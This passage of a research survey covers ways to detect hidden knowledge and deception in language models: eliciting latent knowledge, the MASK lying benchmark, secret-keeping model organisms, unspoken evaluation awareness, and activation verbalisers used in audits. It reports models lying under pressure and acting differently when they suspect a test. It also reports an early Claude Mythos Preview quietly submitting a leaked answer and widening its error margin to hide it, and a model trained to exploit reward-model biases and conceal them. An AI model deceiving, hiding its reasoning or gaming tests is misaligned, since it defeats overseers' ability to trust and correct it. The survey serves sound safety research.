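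The two groups' scores overlap a lot, with standard deviations of 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.82. A cut-off of 0.30 would pass about 56% of the faithful models and between 1% and 2% of the unfaithful ones. A high score is therefore strong evidence of a faithful report, but an auditor can conclude little from a low score. Atkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and claim only to distinguish groups of models.

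The 32 pairs are also not fully independent, because every faithful model in this comparison is built on the step-3,000 model and every unfaithful one on the step-1,000 model. Any other difference between those two starting points would affect all 32 pairs, so the similarity score might partly measure how long the underlying model had trained.

The method may not work for the self-reports people care about most. The preferences tested were very simple, each a weighted sum of five numbers, and the models learned them through small adapters on a single model family, Qwen. In a partial replication, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 also learned to report its preferences faithfully and stored them early, but its faithfulness didn't lag behind its choices as Qwen's did.

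The reports also describe a lasting trait, which a model could store as a fact about Gregor Samsa and look up for both tasks. Such a report would count as grounded, but it's different from noticing a state as it happens, as in Lindsey's experiment. An outsider can also learn the preferences without the report, as the researchers did from 16 choices per character. Singh and colleagues argue that in the original version of the method, the model's access is privileged only relative to someone who can't watch it choose.

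Computing the similarity measure requires the model's weights, so a user of a commercial chatbot can't do it. A company could try it on its own model, for instance one that recommends job candidates, to see whether the parts that produce the recommendation also produce the explanation. Atkinson and colleagues haven't tested the measure on decisions like that, where the score can't be checked because nobody knows the true reasons in advance.

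## Models that know something and do not say it

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how a developer can get honest answers to questions nobody can check. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the doors and locks, and its owners watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show under each possible plan, and another part picks the plan whose predicted footage looks best.

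An AI that predicts the camera footage a plan for guarding a diamond would produce can know that the plan fails even when the footage looks fine. For example, a thief could take the diamond and tape a photo of it in front of the lens, and the owners would see what they always see. The AI may well represent the photo in its activations, since it has to model the scene to predict the footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report what it has worked out.

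An obvious method is to add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The owners reward it for right answers in cases they can check. Christiano and colleagues object that two very different reporters would do equally well, one that translates what the predictor represents about the diamond and one that reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

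| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Person-imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes up a photo | A diamond | No | Yes |

If the owners train only on cases like the first two, both reporters get every question right and earn the same reward. If a case like the third is included by mistake, the fooled owners label it "yes", and the training penalises the honest reporter.

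None of this shows that a network would learn to imitate people. Translating might be simpler and therefore easier to learn, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that it always is, because a powerful predictor might represent the vault in terms so foreign to us that imitating a person is simpler than translating. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, though a developer with one particular model could reasonably accept one without that guarantee.

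The ambiguity is also the main valid point in Mason and Anand's theorem about what a supervisor can teach. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) has since restated the problem with causal influence diagrams, which map what an agent observes and what earns it reward.

### Contradicting a belief under pressure

An observer who sees only text can catch a model that answers one way when asked neutrally and another way when it has a reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, with the intent that the listener believe it. They treat the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive as its belief.

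Each example has a question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4%). The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to answer falsely, for example a request for a press statement. The researchers then ask the question neutrally three times, and if it is a yes-or-no question, they also ask two indirect ones. A second model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares them. A model that says 8% both under pressure and when asked neutrally is honest but inaccurate. If it says 11.4% when asked neutrally but 4% under pressure, it is accurate but has lied.

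None of the 30 models in the study was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

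Some of the apparent decline in honesty with model size may come from how the score is calculated. It counts a case as no lie if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they hold a consistent belief. If one has such a belief in 90% of all cases and the other in 50%, their lie rates are 45% and 25%, though they are equally dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so they have more cases in which a lie can be counted.

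The definition of lying also requires intent, which the researchers built into the scenarios but didn't check separately. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of scenario, one of which asks a model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that does so is behaving badly, like a speechwriter for a dishonest client, but that isn't the same as deceiving the person who asked.

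MASK's most important assumption is that neutral answers show what a model believes. Ren and colleagues found some support for it when they asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up meant to take it out of its role, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But this check only compares the model's outputs with each other. A model that had learned to say whatever people would believe, like ARC's second reporter, would give the same false answer with and without pressure, so MASK would classify it as honest but mistaken.

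### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can train models to deny knowing something even when asked neutrally, then study them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact but deny knowing it. As with planted hints in written reasoning, the researchers know the right answer because they supplied it.

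The first model plays a word game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second receives an extra, encoded instruction, follows it, and never reveals it. The third answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. The first and third models had to infer their secrets from training examples that never stated them.

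The researchers then tested whether the models had learned the facts. They asked the third model, for instance, to choose between two answers where the better one depended on the user's gender. Before training, the models did little or no better than chance on such tasks, but afterwards they did about as well as a model whose prompt contained the secret.

The auditor was another language model, always smaller than the one it examined. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. In the baseline condition it saw only a prompt and a reply. In other conditions it also saw the output of an elicitation method, and the researchers measured how much that helped.

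Some methods read the activations. One, called the logit lens, takes the activations h of a middle layer and multiplies them by the output matrix W, as if that layer were the last. The tokens with the highest scores give an idea of what the model is representing halfway through. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features that people can label. To find the informative ones, the researchers ranked each feature by

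score = (average activation in this prompt) × ln(1/d)

where d is the share of text on which the feature is active. If two features are equally active, one that appears on 0.1% of text gets ten times the score of one that appears on half of it.

Other methods used only inputs and outputs. The best of these had the model continue text the auditor had started, rather than simply answer a question as the assistant. The idea is that training a model to keep a secret mostly changes how it responds as the assistant, and may not carry over to other kinds of text.

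On ordinary chat prompts, information from the activations raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same information from the untrained model didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. On direct questions about the secret, the activation methods also beat the baseline in two of the three settings. But the best output-only methods did much better there, with success rates above 90% for the instruction and for the gender, where guessing would give 50%.

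In the word game, almost no method worked on direct questions. Training had strongly suppressed the one English word, and the output-only methods improved when the researchers found ways around that word. The abstract correctly states that these methods performed best in all settings, but it doesn't mention how badly every method did in this one.

Reading text worked better than reading activations here because the two observers looked at different runs. When a model refuses a direct question, it may not need to compute the secret, so its activations during the refusal needn't contain it, even though its weights still do. An output-only method that gets the model to use the secret reveals it, while reading activations during a refusal reveals little. A good auditor would combine the two by reading activations while the model does something that depends on the secret.

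The instruction and the gender are knowledge that the model withholds, but they probably aren't hidden knowledge under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, because the right outputs reveal them at least as well as the activations do.

The auditors in this comparison were small models that couldn't handle 200 feature descriptions at once, so the researchers had to split the work into stages. A better auditor might get more from the activations. On the other hand, the researchers had earlier found that activation methods did unrealistically well at the word game, because training on a few hundred narrow examples had biased the model's activations towards the secret. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. The output-only methods also need an interface that lets the auditor write part of the text, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. And a real auditor wouldn't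 know in advance that there was a secret, let alone what kind.

### Recognising a test

A model can suspect that it is being tested without being specifically trained to, because test scenarios often look artificial and its training data includes a great deal about how developers test models. Developers use tests to predict how a model will act in real use, and those predictions fail if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

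In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini frequently wrote in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and fewer when they added them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such remarks from frontier models in other environments. It treats this rate as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing so.

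Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model thinks it is being tested without saying so. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, researchers looked at conversations in which another AI played users and organisations to provoke bad behaviour. They removed the conversations that openly mentioned testing. Then they used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words, on the activations just before each of Mythos Preview's replies, and checked the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was being tested.

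In 83.0% of the turns they found no sign of this in either the text or the activations. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, gives the split from its chart:

| Where the awareness appeared | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have noticed about one in seven of the turns that showed awareness. Signs of awareness were much rarer in real use. Of about 2,700 turns from coding work inside Anthropic, seven had them in the activations and none in the text.

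The table also shows that the activation method flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly stated its suspicion (0.3% of all turns, out of 1.1%). The model may have become suspicious only while writing, after the one point where the method measured its activations. If not, the method misses most cases, and the true share of unspoken awareness is well above 6.5%. A second method, a probe trained on prompts that do or don't mention a test, agreed only weakly with the first.

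Mythos Preview had unspoken awareness of being tested at some point in 28.7% of its separate conversations, a higher rate than when counting by turn. In one conversation, a user of an invented black-market site asked it to order weapons-grade uranium. It refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described the context as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. The model may have thought it was being tested and still refused because of the uranium.

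Anthropic's researchers tested whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour by suppressing the activation directions associated with it in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which steering this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, with the size and direction of the change varying between models.

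The card also describes models withholding more specific information. In one case, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. A search it wrote was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without mentioning this, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Its reasoning stated this plan explicitly, but the submitted answer gave no sign of it. In the model's activations, features linked to cheating were inactive during the search and became strongly active once the answer appeared, so the overly broad search was probably an accident.

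### Turning activations into sentences

A probe tests for one thing that a researcher chose in advance. This is a serious limitation when nobody knows what information a model has but leaves out of its outputs, so several teams have trained models to describe activations in ordinary language.

*LatentQA* trained a language model to take activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, which consistently improved their answers in unfamiliar settings. In one example, a model plays a word game with the secret word "tree", and an oracle that takes its activations as input identifies both the model's goal and the word.

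It's hard to check whether an oracle reads the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle could instead reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If the model has been reading about a murder, the oracle may reconstruct the story, guess who did it and report the guess as the model's belief. This is the same problem ARC described. Researchers have to train oracles on questions whose answers they know, usually because the answer is in the text, and on those questions an oracle that draws its own conclusions gets the same reward as one that reads the model's.

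Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid needing answers. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new activation ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h. They measure success by the share of variance explained,

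FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their verbalisers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective at least partly breaks the tie between ARC's two reporters. A description of what a person would believe about the vault would leave out the photo, so the reconstructor couldn't put the photo back into the activation, and the score would drop. The size of the drop depends on how much of the activation's variance the photo accounts for. A score of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, so a description could omit a fact that accounts for a thousandth of the variance with almost no effect on the score. The objective also doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable ones by first training both copies on summaries of text written by Claude.

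### How the descriptions hold up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions relied on a private code by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The researchers also changed the descriptions to see if the model's behaviour would follow. In one set-up, they told Claude Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it in the user turn for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions mentioned it repeatedly. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token, as in the concept-injection experiments. Opus then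 gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector of the same size. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The set-up is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment on rhymes, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

The descriptions contain many false details. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", although the text was about a rabbit and a carrot and contained nothing like it. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than particulars, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These findings cover only claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. The researchers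 don't assume that the same error rates apply to claims about the model's thoughts, which can't be checked in the same way.

For test awareness, they checked whether the measurements moved in the right direction. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them suggested a test. The share of aware transcripts was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. After they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the share was equal or lower in all of them, though some differences were within the noise.

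By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned it in text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, puts awareness at 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If a share f of the descriptions suggests a test, and the tokens are independent, the share of flagged transcripts is 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰. An f of only 0.6% is then enough to produce a result of 26%, and reading ten tokens instead of 50 would have given about 6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare conditions.

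It is also unclear whether every flagged description reflects a belief about being tested. The method flagged two of 50 coding transcripts from real work, and both were conversations about designing tests. On SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems, one description that counted as aware only noted that the task's format matched the benchmark. A model can recognise that format without concluding that it is being tested. The blackmail test, in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, gives better evidence. In one transcript, Opus declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, the method found awareness less often than reading the text did, because its 50 random tokens often missed the passage where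 the model mentioned it.

### Using the tools in an audit

In the most demanding trial, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately corrupted. Part of the model's training text described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

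Without access to the training data, agents with a verbaliser succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a verbaliser for a point just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while descriptions from verbalisers two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive. So if a description doesn't mention a motive, an auditor can't conclude that there isn't one.

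The successes are also ambiguous, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the corrupted model and its weights already contained traces of the Oxford study. It might have named the study from those traces, prompted by an activation that contained only a vague hint. This matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing while it wrote the recipe, but not to an auditor who only wants to learn the secret.

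The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to go much beyond that length, or to use the method on every token while a model is in training.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was relying more on tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading its text. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models.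 The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is fair given an audit that failed more than four times out of five.
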